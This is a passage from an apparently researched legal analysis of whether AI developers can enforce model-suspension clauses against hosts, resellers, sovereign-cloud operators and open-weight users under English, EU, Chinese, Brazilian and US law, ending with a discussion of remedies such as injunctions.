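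It is harder to say where a company performs a promise to *provide* a model online. English law generally treats an international payment as performed where the creditor receives the money. In *Litasco* this was Switzerland, so the Mauritanian prohibition would not have counted even if it had come from legislation. An AI model may run on machines in Virginia for a customer in Munich. An American prohibition is a good excuse under *Ralli* if the contract requires the host to run the model in Virginia, but a much weaker one if the host can lawfully run it in Stockholm. No court seems to have decided this for an AI service.

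An English court recently took a broader approach. In a case discussed in *Foreign illegality and English courts* (Ostendorf, 2025), the Russian-controlled EuroChem group claimed €212 million under bonds from a French and a Dutch bank. Payment would have breached EU sanctions. The court ruled for the banks because they would have had to pay in France and Italy. It added that English public policy would have prevented enforcement even if payment had been due in Russia, because the breach of EU law was serious enough and bank staff risked prison.

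Ostendorf doubts that the earlier cases support this second reason. English courts already had a policy against helping parties who intend from the start to break a foreign law, as Lord Reid explained in *Regazzoni v Sethia* in 1957. EuroChem and the banks had no such intention. If other judges follow the decision, it could help a host whose employees risked prison for obeying a shutdown notice. It could equally help a host that obeyed a foreign suspension and then faced a customer's claim.

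English law also has no good general rule for a temporary prohibition. Its doctrine of frustration, which applies when events make performance impossible or radically different, ends the contract instead of pausing it. Swiss and other civil-law systems can treat performance as temporarily impossible. An English contract therefore needs a written suspension clause more than a Swiss one does.

### Article 9 and the Nikiforidis ruling

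Article 9 of Rome I limits when a court in the EU can apply another country's overriding mandatory rules to a contract. These are rules that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests. A court can apply its own country's overriding mandatory rules, but it may give effect to another country's only if the parties have to perform the contract there and the rules make performance unlawful.

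In *Nikiforidis*, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a judge could go further. As *Republik Griechenland* (2016) recounts, Mr Nikiforidis taught in Germany at a school run by the Greek state, under a contract governed by German law. Greece substantially reduced his pay between 2010 and 2012 and argued that its own legislation allowed the cuts.

The court ruled on 18 October 2016 that German judges could not apply the Greek legislation as law, because Greece was neither the country hearing the case nor the country where the teacher worked. Conflict of Laws' *Pay day* explains that judges could still take such rules into account as facts. The ruling, as quoted in *Mandatory Rules of Third States*, allows this only if the national law governing the contract permits it. The German Federal Labour Court later ruled for the teacher anyway.

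Suppose the American developer and the Brazilian host had chosen Irish law and the courts of Dublin. Under *Nikiforidis*, an Irish judge could not apply the American order as law, because the host has to perform in Brazil. With an express clause, the judge would not need to, because the host promised to stop if such an order was issued, and whether it was issued is a question of fact. Without the clause, the judge could still take note of the order, but nothing in the contract would require the host to stop.

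The result could change if the host had to run the model in the United States, because an American order would then come from the place of performance. Article 9 would allow the Irish judge to give effect to it but not require it. In deciding, the judge would have to consider the order's nature and purpose and the consequences of applying it.

A court can apply its own country's rules over a contract, but only if they meet a fairly strict test. EAPIL's *CJEU Adds Requirements for Application of Overriding Mandatory Provisions* (2024) covers a judgment about compensation for a fatal car accident in Germany. The Court of Justice required a sufficiently close connection with the country hearing the case, and a public interest that the law otherwise governing the dispute could not protect. EAPIL interprets the judgment as applying to contracts too. On that reading, a German judge could not let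 a host ignore its promise just because German law generally protects businesses that depend on a supplier.

English courts have given themselves more freedom, although Article 9 remains part of British law. The usual English view is that *Ralli* is a rule of English contract law, not a rule about applying foreign laws, so Article 9 doesn't restrict it. Ostendorf finds this unconvincing. Arbitrators don't have to follow Rome I the way judges do, but they often consider the same local laws because they want courts to enforce their awards.

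### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute can make even a clear contractual promise unenforceable. The EU's 1996 Blocking Regulation applies only to the foreign laws on its list, but according to Kneppelhout it prohibits companies from complying with those laws even indirectly, through subsidiaries.

After its 2018 update, the list covered American measures on Cuba and Iran but not American export controls in general. It would not have covered the order against Fable 5, so a European host could have obeyed the order without breaking this law.

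A suspension could fall under the regulation if its real purpose was to enforce a listed law. Suppose a German host cuts off a travel company for serving Cuba, but cites a general clause about legal risk. The clause would not protect the host if the host was really obeying the American embargo. The Hague court similarly thought Exact might have breached the regulation by ending its Cuban business.

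The Court of Justice explained how to prove such a breach in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland, whose group earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank in 2018 without giving a reason, shortly after the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank. The court held that a company can generally end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed American law, it has to prove that it had another reason.

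A national court can annul a termination that breaches the regulation, but it must consider whether annulment would cause the company disproportionate economic harm and whether the company asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the American law. A written record of a safety reason would help a cloud host if a suspension affected customers connected to Iran or Cuba.

The EU could add an American AI law to the list, but probably too late to affect a short suspension like that of Fable 5, which was back within three weeks. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the updated list did not take effect until 7 August.

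China has broader powers. Under rules it issued in January 2021, China's commerce ministry can prohibit compliance with a foreign measure that improperly stops Chinese companies from trading with companies in a third country. A company harmed by someone else's compliance can sue for compensation. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or assist discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Regulations issued in March 2025 added detail on how to apply that law.

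The 2021 rules would apply to a model suspension only in some cases. If the United States ordered a host in Singapore to stop supplying a Chinese company, the ministry might well see this as interference with that company's trade. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is the greater risk if an order singles out Chinese customers. An order like the one in June, which excluded every foreigner, is harder to call discrimination against China. A Chinese court might still find discrimination if the order formed part of a wider American policy against Chinese AI companies.

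Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers could also face a challenge in a Chinese court. Anthropic would argue that the ban is its own policy and doesn't carry out any American measure. A customer would point to the company's support for export controls, though that support doesn't mean the ban implements them.

### One-sided standard terms

A clause can also fail because it is unfair to the party that accepted it. This risk depends mainly on the law that governs the contract and is greatest when the developer uses its standard terms without negotiation.

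German law controls standard terms strictly, even between businesses. Under section 307 of the German Civil Code, a term is invalid if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side contrary to good faith. A clause that let a developer order a shutdown whenever it "considers this appropriate" would be at serious risk of being invalid. German courts normally remove an unfair term rather than rewrite it, and then apply the general law, which probably contains no duty to switch off a model.

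Narrow triggers, an outside check and a review date would therefore help the clause survive and reassure the host. Negotiating the clause would take it outside this control, but German courts require real willingness to change it. These rules help the insurer in Munich less because its contract is under Irish law, and choosing foreign law generally avoids the German controls in a cross-border contract like this one.

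Under English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 limits what a company can do when it contracts on its own standard terms. It can't rely on a term that lets it provide no service, or one substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable. This rule mainly affects a developer's power to suspend its own service. It fits a host's duty to stop running the model less well, because that duty requires the host to act rather than excusing the developer from providing a service.

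The Brazilian host probably couldn't use the 1977 Act anyway. Its main controls don't apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. A host in Manchester with a local contract would therefore have better protection than a host in São Paulo that signed identical terms.

Irish law gives businesses even less protection. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a promise of reasonable skill and care into contracts for services, but businesses can expressly exclude it. Ireland has no general reasonableness test that covers every suspension clause between businesses. Californian courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but a large cloud company with its own lawyers would struggle to show that a suspension clause was unconscionable.

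Under the EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, an unfair term about data access, data use, or liability for data-related duties doesn't bind a business if another business imposed it. This rule could cover a suspension clause that also locked a customer out of its prompts and stored documents, but probably not one that stopped only the model and left the customer's data available.

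The Data Act also gives cloud customers rights to move their data and digital assets to another provider. These rights could make a suspension less disruptive, but they don't entitle customers to take a copy of Claude. A host should keep customers' data available for transfer while the model is off.

### Taking an award or judgment abroad

If the London arbitrator rules for the developer, the developer can ask a Brazilian court to recognise the award under the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 countries belong to the convention, including Brazil, China, the United States and all the EU's members. Their courts aren't supposed to rehear the dispute, but they can refuse an award on limited grounds, such as lack of proper notice, an arbitrator who exceeded their powers, or conflict with local public policy.

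A court may enforce an arbitration award that gives little weight to a government order, even if the court is in the country that issued the order. In December 1981 an American company stopped exploring for oil in Libya and blamed an American ban on using US passports to travel there. According to Quimbee's *National Oil Corp. v. Libyan Sun Oil Company*, the Libyan side took the dispute to arbitration in Paris. The arbitrators rejected the company's excuse and awarded the Libyan side $20 million. A federal court in Delaware confirmed the award in 1990, although the company argued that this would conflict with American public policy.

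In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice would have to recognise the award before a lower court could enforce it. The host might argue that switching off a hospital's model would violate Brazilian public policy. That argument might succeed if the shutdown seriously endangered patients, but a general preference for keeping American models available should not be enough. Recognition could also take months, and the suspension might be over by then. The developer could ask an arbitrator for an urgent temporary order, but countries differ on whether such an order counts as an award under the Convention, so seeking one might not avoid the delay.

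If the developer and host choose a court instead, two Hague conventions may help them enforce its judgment abroad. The 2005 convention covers judgments from a court to which the parties gave exclusive jurisdiction. The EU, Britain and Singapore belong to it. The 2019 convention covers many other civil judgments, such as those against a defendant who was based in the court's country or agreed to its jurisdiction. It took effect for most of the EU in 2023 and for Britain in July 2025. By 2025, the United States had signed both conventions but ratified neither, and Brazil had joined neither.

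The 2005 and 2019 Hague conventions can cover a final order to stop running a model, as well as an order to pay money, but not a temporary injunction. The 2019 convention also excludes intellectual property matters, so a developer relying on it would do better to claim breach of the promise to stop than infringement of copyright in the model. For the 2005 convention to apply, the contract should give one court exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute. That jurisdiction should still count as exclusive if the contract lets the parties seek temporary orders elsewhere.

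Without a convention, a foreign injunction may be of little direct use. English courts traditionally enforce foreign judgments only for fixed sums of money, and only if the foreign court had jurisdiction under English rules. In *Litasco*, the bank argued that the Mauritanian rulings bound Litasco because it had taken part in the case there. The High Court disagreed because Litasco had disputed those courts' jurisdiction in every document it filed. A developer with a Californian injunction against a London host would therefore probably have to bring a new claim in England for an order based on the contract.

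### Likely results by jurisdiction

The table applies to a host that runs its own copy of the model, has clearly promised to stop, and receives notice of an American order that doesn't bind it directly.

| Where the developer seeks enforcement | Likely result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| England | A court or arbitrator upholds the promise | Whether a local law, or a serious breach of foreign law, excuses the host |
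| Ireland | A court or arbitrator upholds the promise | Whether the claim looks like indirect enforcement of the American order |
| Germany | A court upholds a negotiated promise with narrow triggers | Whether German law governs, and whether the clause is an unfair standard term |
| Netherlands | A court upholds the promise if the order alone triggers the duty | Whether the wording also requires the host to prove impossibility |
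| Brazil | The courts recognise a foreign award, probably after some months | Public policy, especially where hospitals or other essential services use the model |
| China | A court may enforce the promise if the order does not target Chinese interests | Whether the authorities treat the order as improper or discriminatory |
| California | A court or arbitrator upholds the promise | Whether another country will enforce the resulting order against the host |

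## Who is bound: resellers, sovereign clouds and holders of open weights

A court can hold a host to its promise to stop running a model, but it generally can't enforce that promise against a company that never made it. Suppose an American developer has a good suspension clause in its contract with a Brazilian host. The host sells access to a software firm, which builds a note-taking tool on the model and sells it to clinics. The developer has a contract only with the host, so the clause generally doesn't bind the software firm or the clinics.

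Privity hardly matters if only the host has a copy of the model, because the clinics lose the tool as soon as the host obeys the developer. It becomes a problem when someone further down the chain also has a copy. For example, the software firm might have installed the model on a large hospital's own machines to keep patients' records inside the building. That copy would still run even if the host obeyed at once.

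### Three ways to bind the rest of the chain

A flow-down clause works only if every contract in the chain repeats it. If the host omits the clause from its contract with the software firm, the developer can sue the host but has no contractual claim against the firm or the hospital. Even if the firm's contract with the hospital contains the clause, the hospital owes the duty only to the firm, which has not promised anyone that it will enforce it.

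A company that buys a host's data centre, including the machines that hold the model, might not take over the host's contracts, so it might also escape the suspension clause. The ban on supplying the model to anyone who hasn't accepted that clause should therefore cover the sale of those machines.

Cohere tries to limit how far access to its models can be passed on. Its Bedrock terms, published by AWS, let end users reach them only through a customer's application. If an end user breaks the rules, the customer must follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting that user off. This duty would not apply to an end user, such as a clinic, that has done nothing wrong. Customers also may not use the models from "restricted locations" such as China and Russia, and Cohere can add a location by advising the customer. This would let Cohere forbid use in a particular country without amending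 the contract, though the ban might still depend on customers there choosing to stop.

A developer can also make each customer accept its terms directly, as Anthropic and Cohere do on Bedrock. This works even if the host's own contract with the customer says nothing about suspensions. But the terms bind only the customer that accepts them. If a reseller opens the account, the reseller's customers may not have agreed to the developer's terms.

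Some users never see the developer's terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley noted that people had to accept Meta's terms to download its Llama models from the official source, but that a third-party website offered the image generator Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. People also upload copies of models with the licence changed or missing. Most American courts bind a website's users to its terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, but users get no such notice when the terms are missing.

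The third method is to give the developer a right to enforce a contract between two other companies. English law has allowed this since 1999 if the contract says so, and Californian law and China's Civil Code allow it too. Ireland has no general statute of this kind, so a developer shouldn't rely on third-party rights if Irish law governs the contract between the host and the deployer.

Sinnet, the Chinese company that operates AWS's Beijing region, uses all three methods for ordinary software (Sinnet, 2026). It passes Microsoft's restrictions on to every customer that uses Microsoft's software there, and makes Microsoft "an intended third-party beneficiary" with the right to enforce them. Customers who use certain Nvidia software agree to Nvidia's own licence. An AI developer could ask for similar terms, but they would need to include a duty to stop using the model on request. Microsoft's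 restrictions contain no such duty for its software, so the right to enforce them doesn't let Microsoft make a customer stop on request.

### Clouds with a separate operator

A customer in AWS's Beijing region has a contract with Sinnet, not Amazon. If AWS promised a developer to suspend a model on all its clouds, that promise wouldn't bind Sinnet. The developer would need Sinnet to make the promise directly, or at least to make it to AWS, with AWS willing to enforce it.

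Sinnet's published terms give it some power to act but no duty to the developer. Customers must follow the licences of any software they run. Sinnet may ask a customer to remove content that breaks the law, violates a material term or misappropriates someone else's rights, and may remove the content if the customer hasn't done so within two business days. It can act without notice if a government orders or requests removal. The terms don't specify a Chinese government, but the content must still fall into one of the prohibited categories. An American order against a model that is lawful in China probably wouldn't be enough. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have a better argument, because misappropriation is one of those categories.

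The question hardly arises for Claude, since Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. The 4 November 2026 version of AWS's documentation for Fable 5 lists 33 regions from which customers can use the model. The list includes neither mainland China nor the AWS European Sovereign Cloud.

In most of those regions, customers have only "global" access, so AWS may process a request anywhere in the world. A customer in São Paulo can therefore use Fable 5 even if no copy is running in Brazil. To find out whose promise it needs, a developer should check which company operates the machines that run the model, because the customer's location may be a poor guide.

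Unlike the Beijing region, the European Sovereign Cloud has no outside operator. AWS runs it itself, according to Wittig's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* (2026). An AWS speaker quoted in Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* said that only EU residents who are physically in the EU can operate it. Customers contract with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, an Amazon subsidiary in Luxembourg, according to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, a guide by the consultancy Towards the Cloud.

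A developer's agreement with Amazon's American parent might therefore not bind the companies that run this cloud. The parent should promise that its affiliates will comply, or the affiliates should sign too. Someone in Europe also has to be on duty when a suspension notice arrives. When AWS posted its notice about Fable 5 in June, it was apparently 3:26 on Saturday morning in Germany.

The models announced for this cloud would not test such a promise. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that AWS planned to add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon both develops and hosts Nova, so it needs no promise from outside its own group. Mistral AI and OpenAI gave up most of their control over the open-weight models when they released the weights.

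Other sovereign clouds have local operators, such as Delos in Germany. In France, Bleu runs Microsoft's technology and S3NS runs Google's. A promise to suspend a model would have to bind these operators too.

| Cloud | Who operates it | Whose promise the developer needs | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AWS region | AWS | AWS | The supply agreement may contain no duty to stop |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's European companies | Those companies, or the parent on their behalf | The agreement may cover only the American parent |
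| AWS Beijing region | Sinnet | Sinnet | AWS's promise does not bind Sinnet, and Chinese law may forbid compliance |
| Delos, Bleu or S3NS | The local operator | The local operator | The operator's contract with Microsoft or Google may omit the clause |

### What open-weight licences allow

Someone who downloads open weights usually has no contract with the developer except the licence. Most open-weight licences give the developer no way to suspend the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that let people use, change and share the material for almost any purpose.

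People still disagree on how open-source principles should apply to weights. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that many leading releases use licences written specially for AI models. Meta, for example, wrote its own for Llama. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow free use but forbid particular harmful uses. The RAIL licence in the table is CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which was released with the original Stable Diffusion in 2022.

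| Licence | Can the developer revoke it? | Territory | Forced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | It doesn't say | No limit | None |
| Apache 2.0 | No, though a user who brings certain patent claims loses the patent licence | Worldwide | None |
| Meta's Llama licences | Yes, if the user breaks the terms | Worldwide, but some versions exclude users based in the EU | None |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No, but the user must obey the restrictions on use | Worldwide | The user must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |

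The MIT licence has no term making it irrevocable, and lawyers disagree about whether the owner could withdraw it from someone who has obeyed it. A company that had built a product in reliance on the licence would have a good argument that the owner could not. Apache 2.0 removes this doubt because its copyright licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable.

Under the Llama licences, Meta can terminate the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model and stop using it. A foreign suspension order doesn't trigger this duty. A host in Brazil that has complied with the licence could keep using the model, even if Meta had come to think it was dangerous.

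Meta has limited some Llama models by territory. Its policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, though they may still use products that others build with the model. An open-weight licence can therefore exclude a region from the start, but this policy doesn't let Meta add Brazil to the excluded area after a Brazilian host has downloaded the weights.

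The RAIL licence comes closest to allowing a recall. It reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, and its flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to include the use restrictions in the new agreement. If the developer found a dangerous flaw and published a safer version, a host that made no effort to switch would be in breach. But the developer probably couldn't suspend the model by publishing a file that doesn't work as the latest version, and it can't remotely restrict a copy on a disconnected machine.

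A developer could release a model under a licence that ends whenever the developer announces a suspension. Few businesses would want to build on that model if they could get a comparable one under Apache 2.0.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025. It also offered the model through its own app and website. On 30 January the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

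In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open. New downloads resumed on 28 April.

Neither measure stopped other companies from running R1. Microsoft had added the model to its cloud catalogue on 29 January, and AWS made it available the next day. By June 2026, AWS was selling R1 and two later DeepSeek models. A company in Milan could also have downloaded R1 and run it on its own servers.

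The regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data in its own service, so these companies were not defying them. A Milanese company that runs R1 on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to DeepSeek. The case is therefore weak evidence of what hosts would do if a regulator found the model itself dangerous. It does show that suspending the developer's own service has little effect on copies elsewhere. If DeepSeek had wanted to withdraw R1 completely, the MIT licence gave it no clear right to make others stop using it.

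### Licence conditions and ordinary promises

Copyright could solve the privity problem because it applies even to people who have no contract with the owner. Copying a protected work requires permission, which a licence gives on certain terms. But American courts distinguish between a condition, which limits the permission, and a covenant, which is only a promise. Breaking a condition can infringe copyright, whereas breaking a covenant is normally just a breach of contract.

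*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned an open-source project for controlling model trains, managed by Robert Jacobsen. Its licence let people copy and change the files if they kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without meeting those requirements. The trial court thought Jacobsen had at most a contract claim. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the requirements were conditions of the licence, so copying that ignored them could infringe copyright.

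*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result on this point. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, which Blizzard's terms of use forbade. The appeals court held that this ban was a covenant. A player who used the program broke Blizzard's rules but didn't do anything that copyright reserves to the owner, such as making unauthorised copies. Henderson and Lemley explain that the condition must be connected to the owner's rights under copyright.

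A suspension clause could probably be tied to copyright, because running a model requires copying its weights into memory, and American courts have treated this as copying. The developer should write that the licence ends during a suspension. If the host only promises to stop when told, a court is more likely to treat the clause as a covenant than as a condition of the licence. The difference affects who is liable and the remedies for infringement.

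### The argument that developers may not own their weights

All this assumes that copyright protects weights, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the model. American copyright also doesn't protect a process or method of operation, and weights may be little more than that.

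Developers probably can't claim copyright in any other way. They generally don't own the individual works in their training data, and collecting almost everything available on the internet may not be creative enough to qualify for protection. The software that runs a model is probably protected by copyright, but a host can easily run the same weights with different software.

One reply is that copyright protects the compiled form of ordinary software, which is also an unreadable string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software comes from source code that people write, whereas nobody writes the weights. One could respond that developers make many deliberate choices about how a model behaves, but Henderson and Lemley consider this control too indirect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* shares their doubts but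 acknowledges that there is no settled precedent.

The answer may also differ abroad. Britain's 1988 copyright statute protects some computer-generated works that have no human author and gives the rights to whoever made the arrangements needed to create them, so a developer might claim copyright in its weights there. The EU, unlike the United States, grants a right over databases that took substantial investment. But it is doubtful that weights count as a database, and an American developer generally wouldn't qualify anyway.

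Meta has come closest to testing its rights. It gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights soon afterwards. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted copies but, according to Henderson and Lemley, gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

Without copyright, the developer can still bring a breach of contract claim against anyone who accepted its licence. But federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, some contract claims that would create a substitute for copyright. American courts disagree about how far this preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a software licence because a contract affects only the parties to it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying transcriptions.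 Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court found its contract claim too similar to a copyright claim.

Preemption is probably a smaller problem for a negotiated agreement with a host. In 2024 Judge William Alsup rejected the social network X's claims against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the site. He objected to standard terms that would affect hundreds of millions of people, and distinguished them from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Under this distinction, a developer's agreement with AWS would be safer than a licence that anyone can accept with a click. Preemption comes from American federal law, so it probably wouldn't affect a clause under English law in a London arbitration.

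The reason for a suspension might also affect whether it can be enforced. Henderson and Lemley think narrow terms against harmful uses are more likely to survive a legal challenge than bans on competing with the developer. A suspension meant to stop people from designing pathogens should therefore be easier to enforce than one that mainly protects the developer's sales.

Henderson and Lemley don't claim that every such term is unenforceable. Their argument is strongest against open-weight licences and weakest against contracts that a host has signed. In late 2024 they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. Developers may be reluctant to sue because many trained their models on other people's websites and don't want courts to enforce website terms too strictly.

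They would prefer legislators to regulate harmful uses directly. California's 2024 AI Transparency Act does part of this by combining a contract with a statutory duty. Developers of certain systems must require their licensees to keep the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the statute itself requires the licensee to stop using the system. A similar rule for dangerous models would make it easier to deal with hosts in California, but it would not by itself bind the host in Brazil.

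### When trade-secret law helps

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't require a human author, so it can protect closed weights even if copyright doesn't. If a host receives the weights in confidence and keeps running them after its permission has ended, the developer may be able to sue it for misusing a secret. The contract should therefore say that the host's permission to use the weights stops during a suspension.

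The developer can also bring the claim against some people outside the contract. Suppose the Brazilian host secretly sells a copy of the model to a company in Argentina. If the buyer knows that the host had no right to sell it, the developer may have a claim against the buyer. American law and the EU's trade-secrets directive extend liability to people who knew, or should have known, that a secret reached them unlawfully.

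A confidentiality clause could create an unintended duty to stop running a model. Under the terms AWS publishes, Anthropic's customers must promptly destroy Anthropic's confidential information on request, except for automatic backups and records they must keep by law. Cohere's customers must return or destroy its confidential information, which expressly includes its products, and certify that they have done so. These customers have no copy of the weights, but if a host's supply agreement contained similar wording, the developer might be able to demand that the host delete the model.

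The host could reasonably object that it had paid for the right to offer the model, and that the parties presumably didn't intend a confidentiality clause to let the developer cancel that right at will.

Trade-secret law doesn't help with open weights, because the developer has published them. If weights are stolen, the developer may be able to act against the thief and the first few recipients, but the weights may lose trade-secret protection once thousands of people have downloaded them.

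A suspension also does not stop a model that someone has trained on the suspended model's answers. Such a model can reproduce some of the original's abilities without containing any of its weights. Developers' terms often forbid such training, but Henderson and Lemley point out that people post the answers in public datasets. Another company can train on these datasets without having agreed to the developer's terms.

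## What can be done when a suspension is not honoured?

A developer whose host ignores a suspension notice will first try measures that don't need a court. It can disable keys, close accounts and withhold new models, but none of these stops a host that has its own copy of the weights and is willing to keep using it. The developer then needs a court or arbitrator to order the host to stop. Damages are a poor substitute for such an order, because the developer may lose very little when a dangerous model keeps running, and the people in danger have no contract to sue on.

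No developer is publicly known to have sued a host or customer for running a suspended model. No arbitration award on the point is publicly known either, though one may exist, since arbitration is usually confidential. For now, cases on other subjects, including disputes involving a jockey and a car park, have to supply the legal tests.

### Keys, accounts and later models

A developer can revoke a customer's access keys to its own service within minutes if the contract permits it. If the host runs the weights on its own machines, the nearest equivalent is a licence check built into the software. If the check needs a new key every month, the model may keep running for up to a month after the developer suspends it. Daily keys would cut that to a day, but a fault at the developer could then switch off a hospital's model.

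A host can defeat the check by running the same weights with different software. The developer should get the host's written permission before disabling anything remotely, because interfering with software on someone else's computer without permission can break computer-misuse laws. Withholding updates doesn't carry this legal risk, but the old version keeps working.

Anthropic's commercial terms also let it suspend a customer's account at once for breaking the rules on use. Ending the contract for a material breach takes 30 days' notice, and the customer can keep the contract by fixing the breach within that time. But the terms contain no rule against running a suspended model. The customer must obey the laws that apply to its use, which may not include an order addressed only to Anthropic. If the customer had made its own copy of the model, Anthropic could rely on the terms' ban on duplicating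 Anthropic's services.

Closing an account doesn't always keep the customer out. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*, Anthropic found resellers that replaced each banned account with another, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. This is mainly a problem when a suspension covers only certain users or countries, because a fraudulent account can't reach a model that the developer has switched off for everyone.

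Developers have cut off business customers before. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and revoked OpenAI's access two months later.

The best-documented attempt to withhold later models comes from OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX, which bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. A clause in the Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, setting the shutoff for 12 November, and refused to supply new models in the meantime.

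OpenAI then extended the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that the tool will get the newest models. The threat probably helped OpenAI get better terms, but reaching the agreement took 96 days. Nobody had suspended a model in this case, and a developer facing an emergency couldn't wait that long.

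A host with good alternatives can manage without the developer's later models. Cursor's chief executive responded that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, AI Central reports, and Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude the same day. Withholding a model could also breach a contract if the developer has already promised it to the host, and may raise competition-law problems if the developer is dominant.

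### An urgent order to stop

An injunction fits the problem because it orders the host to stop running the model. In England the usual test for a temporary injunction comes from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975). The judge considers whether there is a serious question to be tried, whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more if the temporary order proved wrong.

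The test is easier to meet if the host has promised not to do something. The jockey Kieren Fallon had agreed to ride a horse called Native Khan and not to ride any rival against it, but he planned to ride a rival in the 2011 Derby. A judge refused to stop him, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on the day of the race in *Araci v Fallon*, because courts ordinarily hold people to a clear promise not to do something. A suspension clause should therefore include the words "the Host shall not run the Model", as well as a promise to switch it off.

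A cap on damages can also help a developer get an injunction. In *AB v CD* (2014), a company licensed to market an internet trading platform sought an injunction to stop the owner from ending the licence before an arbitrator could decide the dispute. The contract excluded lost profits and capped damages. The Court of Appeal granted the injunction, reasoning that damages were hardly an adequate remedy if the contract prevented the company from recovering them. Most AI contracts contain limits like these, so a developer could use the same argument against a host.

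American federal courts apply the test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) for a preliminary injunction. The applicant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The public interest requirement lets the developer raise the danger to other people, which it can't do when it claims damages. The host can also use this requirement, for instance by presenting evidence from a hospital that relies on the model.

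A judge can make a temporary order within hours in an emergency, sometimes before hearing from the host. A hearing with both sides may take days or weeks to arrange. Delay often defeats the request, because a developer that waits a month before asking for an urgent order undermines its own claim of urgency. The developer's public statements can also hurt its case. If a host had kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that it risked American penalties, but it would have struggled to argue that the model was dangerous, because it had called the flaw minor.

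Cost may also deter a developer from seeking an injunction. An English court normally makes the applicant promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified, and American federal courts normally require security. For a popular model on a large cloud, that compensation could exceed anything the host would owe under the contract.

Anthropic's terms allow most notices to go by email, but not notices "where equitable relief is sought", and a notice takes effect only when the other side receives it. Anthropic might therefore have to send notice by courier before asking a court for an injunction. A contract with a four-hour deadline should allow all notices to be sent electronically.

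An emergency arbitrator is another option if the arbitration rules provide for one. JAMS, the American organisation that runs arbitrations for Anthropic's customers outside Europe, aims in most cases to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours of a request, and the arbitrator then sets a timetable within about two business days. The London Court of International Arbitration aims to appoint one within three days, who decides within another 14. On the London timetable, a decision against the Brazilian host in the earlier example could arrive 17 days after the request, which is almost as long as the 19-day June suspension. Anthropic's European terms use the United Nations' UNCITRAL arbitration rules, which have no emergency procedure, so under those terms Anthropic would have to go to court for an urgent order.

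Arbitrators cannot punish a host that disobeys them. Since August 2025, English courts have been able to enforce an emergency arbitrator's order. But if the host has no presence or assets in England, the developer has the same difficulty as in enforcing any other award abroad.

### Why damages fit badly

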